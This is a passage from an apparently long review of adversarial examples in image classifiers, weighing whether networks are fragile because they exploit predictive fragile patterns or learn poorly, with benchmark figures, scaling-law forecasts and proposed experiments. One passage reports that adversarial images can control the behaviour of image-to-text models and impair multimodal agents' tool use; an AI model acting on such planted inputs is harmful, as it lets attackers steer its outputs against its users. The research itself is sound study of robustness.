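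The classes in the task differ only along a hidden group of directions, and all other directions contain bell-shaped noise. In a simplified version, one class takes the values −1 and 1 equally often along each hidden direction. The other takes 0 two-thirds of the time, and −√3 and √3 one-sixth of the time each. Values from different classes are always at least 0.73 apart, so anyone who knew the directions could tell the classes apart even after a small perturbation. But both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, as does the noise. The real construction matches many more averages of this kind and slightly blurs the values.

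An algorithm that relies on averages learns almost nothing until it has nearly guessed the hidden directions. The number of possible groups of directions grows exponentially with a power of d, and each query can test only a tiny share. Bubeck and colleagues prove that such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are extremely precise.

They then add one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can quickly learn to use it and reach perfect accuracy, but an attacker who can change it by ρ can make either class look like the other. The task is therefore easy to learn without robustness. About d examples contain enough information to learn it robustly, but no statistical query algorithm can do so efficiently.

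The strict too-dumb account is true of this task, because a robust rule exists and gradient descent fails to find it. But calling gradient descent dumb is misleading when every other algorithm in the class fails too. The too-smart account also describes the result well, since the extra coordinate predicts the label and any efficient learner of this kind has to use it.

Algorithms outside the class could in principle do better, although Bubeck and colleagues believe that the task is hard for them too. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents a different task that is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. This task has a robust rule that can withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) notes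 that the rule is also efficient to run, so the only difficulty is finding it.

Nobody knows whether anything similar is true of photographs. They can't be as hard as these tasks, where efficient learners can barely beat chance under attack, because adversarial training is efficient and Mądry and colleagues' network did far better than that. The hardness results could still apply to the remaining gap between such networks and people, but nobody has shown that they do. Computation is not the obstacle for the concentric spheres, since measuring a point's distance from the center is enough to classify it.

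### Why larger images can make networks more fragile

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace part of the problem to how networks start out. Designers scale the initial random weights so that a unit's output stays about the same size however many inputs it has. With d inputs, a typical weight is then about 1/√d. The attack on a linear classifier, with steps of size ε, therefore shifts the output by about

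ε · d · (1/√d) = ε · √d

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the shift in output would grow in proportion to d, because they did not allow for the weights getting smaller. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one of 256 by 256 has 196,608. With an ε of 0.01, the output shifts by about 0.55 for the small image and 4.4 for the large one, compared with a typical output of 1.

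Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth occurs in untrained ReLU networks with many layers, including convolutional ones. Their theorems don't cover networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. Many of the experiments above used ResNets, which have these connections.

To test whether training removes the effect, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 pixels by copying pixels, then trained a similar network at each size. Standard accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients still grew in proportion to √d and the networks became easier to fool.

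This result is hard to explain on the too-smart account, because the enlarged images contain no new patterns, but it fits the too-dumb account much better. A network could average the copies of each pixel and then classify the small image. Averaging can't increase the largest change to a pixel, so this network would be exactly as accurate and robust as one trained on the originals. Ordinary training did not find that solution. With enough adversarial training, the dependence on image size disappeared, as if the network had first shrunk the images. Accuracy hardly fell until the dependence was almost gone.

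Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copying pixels doesn't add. On 12 groups of ImageNet classes, ordinary networks again became more fragile as the images got larger. But adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on shrunken ones. This suggests that the fragility comes more from the networks and their training than from the size of the images.

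It may also be better to count the independent directions in which an attacker can change an image than to count its pixels. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) varies the number of directions while keeping the image the same size. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency attacks had already shown that an attacker doesn't need all of these directions.

Image size can't explain all of the fragility. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training could remove the effect of image size, but strengthening the training further quickly lowered accuracy. At that point, many successful attacks were still invisible to people.

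## Do scale and adversarial training remove the fragility?

Scale and adversarial training have removed much of the fragility, but the best network on the main public leaderboard still mislabels about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about how far these methods could go. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats their exchange as a prediction to check against later experiments.

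Yudkowsky used "squiggles" to mean places where a learned function departs from what people intended, on inputs that look typical. He accepted that gradient descent could eventually produce human-level cognition, since natural selection had done so. But he expected squiggles to remain, and wrote that nobody could remove them "just by using more computing power in bounded in-universe amounts". He also doubted that, by the time people were trying to build artificial general intelligence, anyone would have a competitive form of supervised learning without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find.

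Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to correctly classify every perturbation of natural images than to classify most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. He also questioned whether systems need to agree exactly with people. He wanted systems that never make a catastrophic error, and a system can avoid such errors by a wide margin without matching human judgement everywhere.

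Christiano's view gains support if robust accuracy climbs towards the human level as networks and datasets grow, and Yudkowsky's does if it levels off far below. But neither gave a number. "Enough" capacity could be more than anyone can afford, and "in-universe amounts" of computing power include far more than anyone can buy. A test with a fixed perturbation budget is also narrower than Yudkowsky's claim, because a powerful intelligence could look for errors anywhere.

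### When attacks on networks also work on people

Mądry and colleagues provided some of the early evidence for Christiano's side when they found that adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains this by the shape of the decision boundary, which has to go around a small region surrounding each image, not just the image.

Their robust MNIST network also failed in a more understandable way. Its accuracy held up until the ℓ2 budget reached about 4, and by then the attacks made changes a person would recognise. PGD erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and removed the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Some meaningless speckle remained, and Mądry and colleagues warned that other kinds of attack could still succeed.

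Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers also affect people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They trained classifiers against changes of ℓ2 length up to 1, 3 or 10, then attacked them with changes of length up to 30. They showed the altered images to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The attacks changed people's answers as well as the networks', while random changes of length 30 had no effect on people. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, so surprisingly small changes can shift people's answers from one category to another.

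A change of length 30 is still large for this field. The images have 150,528 pixel values, so the change averages about 20/255 per value. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows a length of at most 6. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the perturbations that fool ordinary networks also fool people.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the result as a clue that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, could remove the squiggles. The result is good evidence that a robust network and a person respond to some of the same features, but weaker evidence that the other failures are disappearing. A network can share some human weaknesses and still have many of its own.

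### Robust accuracy since 2017

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes networks that give random answers, run an optimisation for each input or have gradients that are zero almost everywhere, because these defences often block gradient-based attacks without making the network much more robust.

Standard tests like this matter because researchers often overestimate their defences. One network on the list had a reported robust accuracy of 58%, which AutoAttack reduced to 53.4%. In a copy of RobustBench from late 2020, four published defences kept less than 2% accuracy.

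The table shows how the leading results have changed.

| Test | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
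| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust ResNet-50, 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best in 2024 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The 2024 figures may still be the records. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much standard accuracy models lose when they are made robust, reports that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

One competing claim comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024). In *MeanSparse*, they added a step to trained networks that suppresses small variations in their features, and reported that this raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6% to 62.1% on ImageNet. But Croce and colleagues list the modified networks at 73.1% and 58.9%, slightly below the originals. Croce and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may be because they accept results from stronger attacks.

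Larger networks and more data have both raised robust accuracy, as Christiano expected. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues trained three networks of increasing size partly on computer-generated images, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.5% to 63.4% and then 66.1%. In 2023 Singh and colleagues trained four sizes of one design on ImageNet. From the smallest to the largest, robust accuracy rose from 49.5% to 57.7% and standard accuracy from 72.7% to 77.0%. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues had kept one large design the same size and raised its robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% by adding training images.

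These gains apply to the kind of attack used in training and may not extend to other changes. Croce and colleagues found the same weakness to fog as Yin and colleagues. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4% and three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training did help on average across many types of corruption. Still, a reader commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suspected that adversarial training treats only symptoms, and pointed out that the trainer has to specify in advance what an attacker may do. This is a serious problem for anyone answering Yudkowsky, who considers an attacker with no such limits.

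### How far could more computing power go?

At the current rate of return, computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap with people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The training sets contained between 5 million and 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images, part of which measures performance under attack:

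L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

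The formula helped Bartoldson and colleagues use their computing power better than earlier researchers, who had trained networks that were too large for their datasets. One of their networks reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which was more than three times as large and reached 70.7%. A larger network, trained with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, set the record of 73.7%.

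The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also score about 90% on these attacked images, and that a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human accuracy. That is roughly a billion times what their record network used, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

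This forecast supports Christiano's view of what is possible and Yudkowsky's view of what is practical. But it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, and the plateau depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law, which has no E and therefore no plateau. For one set of generated images, it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the minimum of 0.55 or 0.56 given by the two formulas with a plateau. The forecast also assumes today's training methods and a single network design, and a better method could considerably change the compute needed.

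### Some attacked images no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated the plateau by examining the attacked images. Their best network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified these images with and without the perturbations, and were on average 25% less accurate on the perturbed versions.

The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if at least two of four raters (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them.

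Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The other 1,902 images were still recognisable. The network would have mislabelled some of them without an attack, but many must be adversarial examples in the ordinary sense.

The comparison favors people. The attacks targeted the network, and nobody searched for the perturbations that would most confuse a human rater. The estimate also assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. The raters knew the research, and three people are too few for a precise estimate.

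GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the 2,629 attacked images, compared with about 64% for the average person. The attacks were designed for a different network, so this result doesn't measure how well GPT-4 would withstand attacks designed for it. In 2023 Bailey and colleagues reported that adversarial images could control the behaviour of models that generate text from images.

More recent systems also seem to be vulnerable. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of methods for testing robustness, cites work on multimodal agents, which act on images and text. That work found that adversarial perturbations systematically impaired the agents' ability to match words to the right parts of an image and to use software tools. This is evidence that the problem persists in larger systems, but without an error rate at a fixed attack budget, it doesn't show whether scale has helped.

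Adversarial training would be expensive for such systems. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that with the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much compute, and ordinary training of the largest models is already very expensive. Christiano's guess was about scale and adversarial training together, so a large model without adversarial training is a poor test of it.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

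If every robust network had to be less accurate, that would favour the too-smart account, because fragile patterns would then carry information a network can't get elsewhere. Bunzel compared the standard accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of ordinary networks, of the same design where possible. One of his datasets, CIFAR-100, is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table shows the average loss of standard accuracy in percentage points.

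| Test | All matched networks | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

About half of the matches used a related design because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one. The ordinary results also came from many sources with different training methods. But when Bunzel used only exact matches, the loss was similar except on CIFAR-100, so the approximate matches probably don't explain most of the loss.

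These averages combine old and new networks, and the loss in standard accuracy has shrunk over time. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about eight points. The 2024 record holder has a standard accuracy of 93.7%, about one point below the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, and its robust accuracy is 30 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network. The comparison with the ordinary network favours the record holder, which was larger and trained mostly on generated images. An ordinary network with the same advantages might do better, and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%.

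Extra data can improve both standard and robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues added images in 2020, standard accuracy rose from 85.3% to 91.1%, and robust accuracy rose too. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from having too few examples, as the theoretical work on sample requirements would suggest, and not from a permanent conflict between the two goals.

Combining networks further reduces the loss of standard accuracy. The most robust single network on CIFAR-100 has 75.2% standard accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, a hybrid of a robust and an ordinary network, scores 83.1% and 41.8%, gaining about eight points of standard accuracy and losing less than one point of robust accuracy. The too-smart account can explain the gain, since the ordinary network presumably contributes fragile patterns that help classify natural images. But the hybrid shows that a classifier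 can benefit from an ordinary network without becoming as fragile as one.

Adversarial training may also lower accuracy by teaching the network wrong labels, a problem unrelated to useful fragile patterns. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the attacks used during training produce invalid images too. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer and the trainer still labels it "horse", the network learns from a wrong label. A smaller attack budget, or one that accounted for how the image looks to people, could then reduce the loss of accuracy.

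So the measured loss is real, but it does not show how much accuracy a network must lose to become robust. The loss would support the too-smart account only if it persisted when both networks had the same data and enough capacity, and when the attacks left the true class unchanged.

### A robust rule can exist without being learnable

In common image datasets, the classes appear to be far enough apart for a rule to be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that images from different classes lie further apart than the usual perturbation budgets. Suppose that any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, and that a rule gives every input the label of the nearest image in the complete dataset, including the test images. If an attacker moves an image by at most ε, the altered image is still within ε of the original and more than ε from every image of another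 class. The rule therefore labels every image in the dataset correctly, with or without an attack.

This rules out one version of the trade-off, in which natural images of different classes are so close together that no function could separate them robustly. But the rule uses the labels of the test images, and a learner has only the training images. Even when classes are far apart, images within a class may not be close together, so a new photograph of a dog may be closer to a training photograph of a truck than to any training photograph of a dog. Nearest-neighbour classification failed on the well-separated concentric spheres for a similar reason. The network that Schmidt and colleagues trained also withstood attacks on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on most new images.

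Even if some rule also worked on new images, a network might be too small to implement it, or training might take too long to find it, as in the tasks Bubeck and colleagues constructed. So separation between classes alone doesn't establish the strict too-dumb account.

The lookup rule can also disagree with people. It would still label the attacked picture that no longer looked like a horse "horse", because the nearest natural image would be the original. The distance between natural images doesn't show where human judgement changes in the space between them.

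## Which experiments could tell the accounts apart?

The most informative experiments change one aspect of training and keep the rest fixed. In the most direct test of this kind, convolutional networks became fragile on computer-generated faces and digits even though the most accurate possible rule for those images was robust. More familiar findings fit both accounts. Attacks may transfer between similar networks because the networks learn the same predictive patterns or because they share a failing. Adversarial training may help because it stops a network from using fragile patterns that predict the label or because it leads the network to a better rule that ordinary training misses.

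The table gives the predictions of the strict version of each account.

| Experiment | Too smart | Too dumb |
|---|---|---|
| Try one network's adversarial examples on similar networks | They transfer | They transfer |
| Train adversarially | Robustness rises | Robustness rises |
| Keep the data, change the learner | Equally accurate learners are about equally fragile | Some learner is just as accurate and much more robust |
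| Keep the learner, change how much accuracy the fragile pattern adds | Reliance on the pattern disappears when it adds nothing | Reliance continues when it adds nothing |
| Continue ordinary training from robust weights | Robustness falls only as predictions on new images improve | Robustness falls without any such improvement |
| Use data for which the best rule is known | The network is about as robust as the most accurate rule | The network is fragile although the most accurate rule is robust |

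### Same data, different learner

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared plain SGD with Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets. Both move weights with small gradients further than SGD does. The researchers turned off several common additions to training, including momentum and weight decay, and chose each learning rate by accuracy on held-out images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks.

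| Budget | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| 1/255 | 53.9% | 50.6% | 47.9% |
| 2/255 | 21.3% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| 4/255 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The three optimisers produced almost equally accurate networks, but SGD's were more robust to small attacks. On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.1, SGD's network kept 31.5% accuracy and the others kept less than 9%. Some of the fragility therefore comes from the optimiser and isn't needed for accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, half the usual size, all three networks failed on almost every image, so most of the fragility has some other cause.

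Ma and colleagues trace the difference to what they call irrelevant frequencies. When they removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, either the weakest or the highest, accuracy on unmodified test images hardly changed. They then added random noise to test images in one of ten frequency bands at a time. Noise in the lowest band harmed all the networks about equally. As the band rose, the noise soon stopped affecting the SGD networks but could still seriously harm the others, especially on CIFAR-100.

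The experiment shows that the information in these frequencies is redundant, but not that it is irrelevant. A network can do without them, but they may still predict the label, as Yin and colleagues found when they trained networks on high-frequency detail alone.

A small example shows how an optimiser can create unnecessary fragility. Suppose every input has the form (3a, a) and a linear model has to output 10a. The weights (3, 1) and (2.5, 2.5) both do this. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches (3, 1) because every gradient is a multiple of the input, while an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient moves both weights equally and reaches (2.5, 2.5). If an attacker adds (0.1, −0.3) to an input, a direction in which natural inputs never vary, the first model's output stays the same and the second's falls by 0.5.

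Ma and colleagues analyse this sign-only method as a simplified version of Adam and RMSProp. In their linear model, the expected loss under an ℓ2 attack, for any weights w that fit the data perfectly, is

ε² · ‖w‖² / 2

so smaller weights are more robust. In a test with three input values, the loss under attack was about 15% higher with the sign-only method than with gradient descent. But gradient descent did not find the most robust solution either. It never changes the weights in directions where the data do not vary, so any random starting weights there remain.

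The evidence that weight size explains the difference is weaker for deep networks. Ma and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each network could amplify a change to its input. On CIFAR-100, the limits were nearly equal, at 40.4 for SGD, 41.9 for Adam and 41.7 for RMSProp. Yet average accuracy on noisy and attacked images was 55.7% for SGD, 45.3% for Adam and 47.6% for RMSProp.

All three optimisers follow gradients, so this study can't show whether gradient descent itself is biased towards fragile rules. Guess and check, which draws weights at random, would be a more direct comparison. Alexander and colleagues describe two earlier studies of it with conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that it generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein said that confounding factors had affected that comparison, and found that guess and check generalised worse, especially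 in wide networks.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes Chiang and colleagues' result to the architecture. Standard networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, which often generalise if they fit the training data. The result held under a different loss function but disappeared with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

These comparisons concern accuracy on new data, and Alexander and colleagues did not test robustness in their experiments. A useful follow-up would match networks from both methods for standard accuracy and then attack them. If the guessed networks were just as fragile, gradient descent would not be the cause, although the architecture still could be. But guessing is practical only for tiny training sets. If a random network had an even chance of getting each of 20 labels right, it would fit all 20 about once in a million draws.

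### Same learner, different data

Another test keeps the learner the same and varies how much the fragile pattern improves accuracy. This added value is the accuracy of the best rule that uses all the patterns minus that of the best rule that uses only sturdy ones. In the earlier example of a thousand weak clues, the added value is about five percentage points.

Existing experiments mostly try to remove the fragile pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues did with their robustified images. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) proves a related result for support vector machines, classifiers that try to leave the largest possible gap between two classes. A simple dataset can be altered so that the best ordinary support vector machine gives no weight to any of the weak clues. Such work shows that changing the data can change what a model learns, but a model can't learn a pattern that has been removed,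 whether or not the pattern was needed for accuracy. A better test would leave the fragile pattern alone and make a sturdy one more reliable, so that the fragile one adds less to accuracy.

The loss function complicates this test, because cross-entropy rewards confidence as well as correct answers. Suppose a sturdy pattern already leads a network to give the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a fragile pattern raises this to 0.99. Accuracy does not change, but the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010. Training could therefore lead a network to use a fragile pattern that adds nothing to accuracy, and that would be a fault in the objective. Researchers should measure how much a fragile pattern improves both accuracy and loss.

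### Ordinary training from a robust start

Continuing ordinary training from an already robust network can show whether the network has to give up robustness to predict better. Gilmer and colleagues ran one such test on the spheres, starting from a perfect solution. The equivalent test on photographs should start from the weights of an adversarially trained network, use the same images, and track robust accuracy and test loss together.

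Several studies of fine-tuning (further training of an existing network, usually on a new task) come close to this. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked seven fine-tuning methods on five datasets. Robustness and accuracy both rose at first, then robustness fell as the networks fitted the new data more closely. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, most methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robustness fell somewhat more slowly with methods that adjust only a small number of parameters in or around the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an image.

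According to the study, the networks came to exploit fragile patterns to gain accuracy. This fits the too-smart account, but the curves alone do not establish it. The networks were learning a new task at the same time, so they could also have lost robustness by overwriting useful older features.

A similar rise and fall occurs without an attacker. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) measured how much better networks did on unfamiliar kinds of images than their ordinary accuracy would predict. This advantage grew during fine-tuning, peaked and then gradually disappeared. Networks trained from random weights never had it.

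The starting weights can also make a network more fragile. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that networks first trained normally on ImageNet were usually more accurate but less robust on a new task than networks without that training. Fine-tuning all the layers left them more robust than fine-tuning only some.

An experiment that starts ordinary training from robust weights also needs a control run that continues adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports such runs for two robust ImageNet networks. One network's error rate under ℓ∞ attacks first fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose by an average of 22.8 percentage points. The error rate of the other, trained against ℓ2 attacks, rose by 31.8 points. Robustness on new images can therefore fall even while the network is still being trained for robustness on the training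 images, so only a larger or faster fall under ordinary training would be evidence that the ordinary loss caused it.

Test loss can fall because a network becomes more confident in answers that were already right. To check for this, researchers can divide the network's outputs, before they are converted to probabilities, by a single number chosen to minimise the loss on held-out images. This changes the network's confidence but not the labels it chooses. If the loss still falls between checkpoints after this correction, the network's predictions have become more informative.

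If robustness fell as predictions improved, that would fit the too-smart account but wouldn't prove it, because the predictions might have improved in another way that kept the model robust. Another training run could test this by lowering the ordinary loss while penalising any drop in robustness. If the model reached the same test loss and stayed robust, the fragile patterns were unnecessary for that level of performance. If it didn't, that wouldn't show they were necessary, because the network could be too small or the penalty could make training harder.

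### Data with a known best rule

When researchers generate the data themselves, they can calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate rule possible. For two equally common classes, it chooses the class more likely to produce the input. If this rule is fragile, a network may be fragile simply because it learned well. If the rule is robust but the network is fragile, the data did not force the network to be fragile.

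The most accurate rule and the most robust one can differ even on very simple data. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) studies two bell-shaped clouds centred on μ and −μ, with equal noise in every direction. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best robust rule is the ordinary best rule for clouds whose centres have moved closer together by the factor

1 − ε/‖μ‖

If the two classes are equally common, moving their centres does not change the boundary, so the most accurate rule and the best robust rule are the same. If one class is more common, the two rules differ. Suppose the centres are each at distance 2 from the midpoint, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 90% of the examples are positive. The most accurate rule scores 98.8% on unmodified data and 91.3% under attacks of size 1, while the best robust rule scores 98.1% and 93.0%. In this example, the robust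 rule has lower standard accuracy even with unlimited data and computing power.

Noise that is larger in some directions than others can also make the two rules differ. *SynBench* (2022), a synthetic-data benchmark, notes that the best boundary then generally changes with the attack budget. A clean test should therefore use equally common classes and check that the most accurate rule is also robust.

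Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built fairly realistic images that allow this. They fitted a statistical model to each of two classes of real images, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, then drew new images from the two models. Each model is a mixture of parts that generate an image as

x = μ + A·z + noise

where μ is an average image, A lists a few ways in which images can vary, and z says how much each variation contributes. The samples were somewhat blurry but varied. Twelve of the datasets contained faces and three contained handwritten digits, and the optimal rule was close to 100% accurate on all of them.

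The robustness of the optimal rule depended on the noise. Suppose a pixel pattern's strength averages zero in both classes, but has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second. The optimal rule assigns an input to the first class if the strength is within about 0.03 of zero. This rule is right about 98.7% of the time, but a change of just over 0.03 moves a typical member of the first class across the boundary. The rule is fragile because it makes good use of the data, as in the too-smart account.

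When every part of both models has the same, very small noise, the optimal rule is to choose the class whose typical images are closer to the input. Let d be the smallest distance between the two sets of typical images. An attack of size δ can move an input at most δ closer to the wrong set and at most δ further from the right one, so it can't change the answer if δ is less than d/2. Richardson and Weiss used this symmetric version to train networks.

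The convolutional networks were accurate but fragile on all 15 datasets. The table shows the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each classifier on smiling and unsmiling faces. In these images, changes below 1.5 were almost invisible and changes of around 3 were obvious.

| Classifier | Average change needed |
|---|---|
| Optimal rule | 3.14 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |
| SVM with a radial kernel | 2.23 |

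An SVM with a radial kernel classifies an input by its similarity to stored training examples, and this similarity decreases with distance. It learned a fairly robust rule from the same images, so the data contained enough information to find one. Training the convolutional network on up to a million images didn't make it noticeably more robust, and neither did adding layers or filters.

This is strong evidence that fragility can arise even when accuracy does not require it, on data much closer to photographs than the spheres are. But it does not show that gradient descent causes the fragility. The SVM differs from the network in architecture and objective as well as optimiser, and it compares distances, which suits these data particularly well because the optimal rule also compares distances. Richardson and Weiss blame suboptimal learning methods, which covers architecture, objective and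 optimiser. The strict too-dumb account also requires that the same network could represent the robust rule, which they did not show.

The objective may also have done little to favor the robust rule. Nearly all of the generated images lie close to the two sets of typical images, so the loss barely depends on what the network does elsewhere. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, similarly explains that when the data leave part of the input space empty, even a perfectly accurate classifier can have adversarial examples, because nothing determines its output in the empty region.

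Adversarial training did not find the optimal rule either. With TRADES, a version with an adjustable weight on robustness, only one setting produced a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal rule or the radial SVM. A rule that was both accurate and robust existed, so high accuracy did not require fragile patterns, and giving them up does not explain the network's lower accuracy. Robust networks trained on photographs may also lose accuracy partly because of the training method.

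The comparison is less clear on real photographs, where the optimal rule is unknown. Richardson and Weiss trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the radial SVM was again more robust than the convolutional network. But the SVM's standard accuracy was 7% lower on average, so the result does not show that a learner can be robust without losing accuracy.

The 2018 paper *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* estimated how robust a classifier of photographs could possibly be. It used a neural network that generates CIFAR-like images and calculated that, for a quarter of them, any classifier can be fooled by a change no larger than a tenth of the image's length. An adversarially trained network could withstand changes only about a tenth as large as this limit. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the limit may be far above what any accurate classifier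 can reach.

A known generator also lets researchers check whether an attack has changed the correct answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier for the concentric spheres that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. The classifier is almost perfectly accurate, but an attacker can move a typical inner point onto the outer sphere by shifting it about 0.7 along the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's output unchanged. A standard robustness test would count that unchanged output as a success, although it is now wrong.

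The same problem affected robust MNIST classifiers. Jacobsen and colleagues altered digits until people read them differently. One kind of change worked on 55% of the images, and robust networks agreed with people on less than 58% of those. Another worked on 21%, and the networks agreed with people on less than 5% of those. A network should not count as having found the robust rule just because it ignores changes.

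### A proposed experiment that combines the designs

The experiment proposed here varies the added value of fragile clues, the learner and the amount of data at the same time.

The data are a smaller version of the earlier example with a thousand weak clues. The two labels are equally common, and each input contains one sturdy cue and 100 weak clues. Each weak clue equals the label times 0.3, plus the same noise as before. Together, the weak clues are still right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker can shift every number by up to 0.6, which again reverses the weak clues but not the sturdy cue. The best possible results are easy to calculate.

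| Sturdy cue is right | Best standard accuracy | Best accuracy under attack | Value added by weak clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 99.95% | 95% | 4.95 points |
| 100% of the time | 100% | 100% | None |

Both learners fit a linear classifier with the logistic loss, starting with all weights at zero. One uses gradient descent, which changes every weight in proportion to its gradient. The other uses coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. Each learner trains once on 100 examples and once on a million. The next table shows what the different explanations predict.

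| Explanation | Sturdy cue right 95% of the time | Sturdy cue right 100% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Too smart | Both learners are fragile | Both learners are robust |
| Too dumb | Both learners may be fragile | At least one learner is fragile, although the same model and loss allow a robust rule |
| Fault in the objective | Both learners are fragile | Both learners are fragile with either sample size, but robust if trained on the worst-case loss |
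| Too little data | More data does not remove the conflict with accuracy | Learners are fragile with 100 examples and robust with a million |

The 95% condition can't tell the accounts apart, because the most accurate rule possible has to use the weak clues. With a million examples, the loss has a single lowest point, so both learners end up with the same rule if they train for long enough. As in the earlier example, that rule fails almost completely under attack.

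The 100% condition is more informative. Coordinate descent starts with the sturdy cue, which has the largest gradient. Since that cue is always right, all training examples have equal loss after each step, so the sturdy cue keeps the largest gradient. Coordinate descent therefore never uses the weak clues, and finds the perfect robust rule from as few as 100 examples.

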